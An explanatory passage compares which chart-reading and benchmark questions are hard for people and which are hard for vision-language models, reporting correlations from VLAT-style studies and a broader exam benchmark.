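Verma and colleagues then checked whether people and models struggled with the same questions. They correlated the share of people who answered each question correctly with the share of a model's ten attempts at it that were correct. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. GPT-4V's correlation with people was between 0.21 and 0.55 on the six tests. When the researchers split the people into two groups, the correlation between the groups was between 0.89 and 1.00, after a standard correction for their smaller size.

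People agreed closely about which questions were hard, but a question's difficulty for people correlated only weakly with its difficulty for GPT-4V. The correlation was much stronger across broad types of task, at 0.94, but that figure rests on only six averages. Across types of chart, it was 0.40, which could be chance.

Newer models scored much higher in a retest. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions and drew new charts in the style of VLAT, so that models could not rely on remembered answers. Public tests carry that risk, which *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) raises for a shorter version of VLAT. In the retest, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash all scored above the human level.

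However, the human scores came from an earlier study that used the original charts, so people and models did not answer the same questions. A higher average does not mean that the models find the same items hard as people do. Seto and colleagues found that, without guidance in the prompt, all three models were poor at identifying what made a chart misleading.

Models from late 2026 have difficulty with different tasks than people do. On the contour plots with misleading labels, two people got 107 of 108 questions right, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%. Humanity's First Exam found a similar mismatch across a much wider range of tasks. People were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, at 76% to 77%, and most accurate on vision, at 84%. Model accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy rankings had a correlation of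 −0.64, so the categories that people found harder tended to be easier for models.

The way questions were selected may explain part of this reversal. Every question had to make at least one model fail. A plain counting question would be enough, but models almost always get logic right, so the writers probably needed unusually tricky logic questions, which are harder for people too.

The mismatch also appears in the final set, where all the questions were fairly easy for people. Models got 89% right on the questions that all four human testers had solved and 93% on those that only three had solved. Pairing charts with photographs that people find equally hard would therefore show where models fall behind people, but it would not ensure that the two sets were equally hard for a model.
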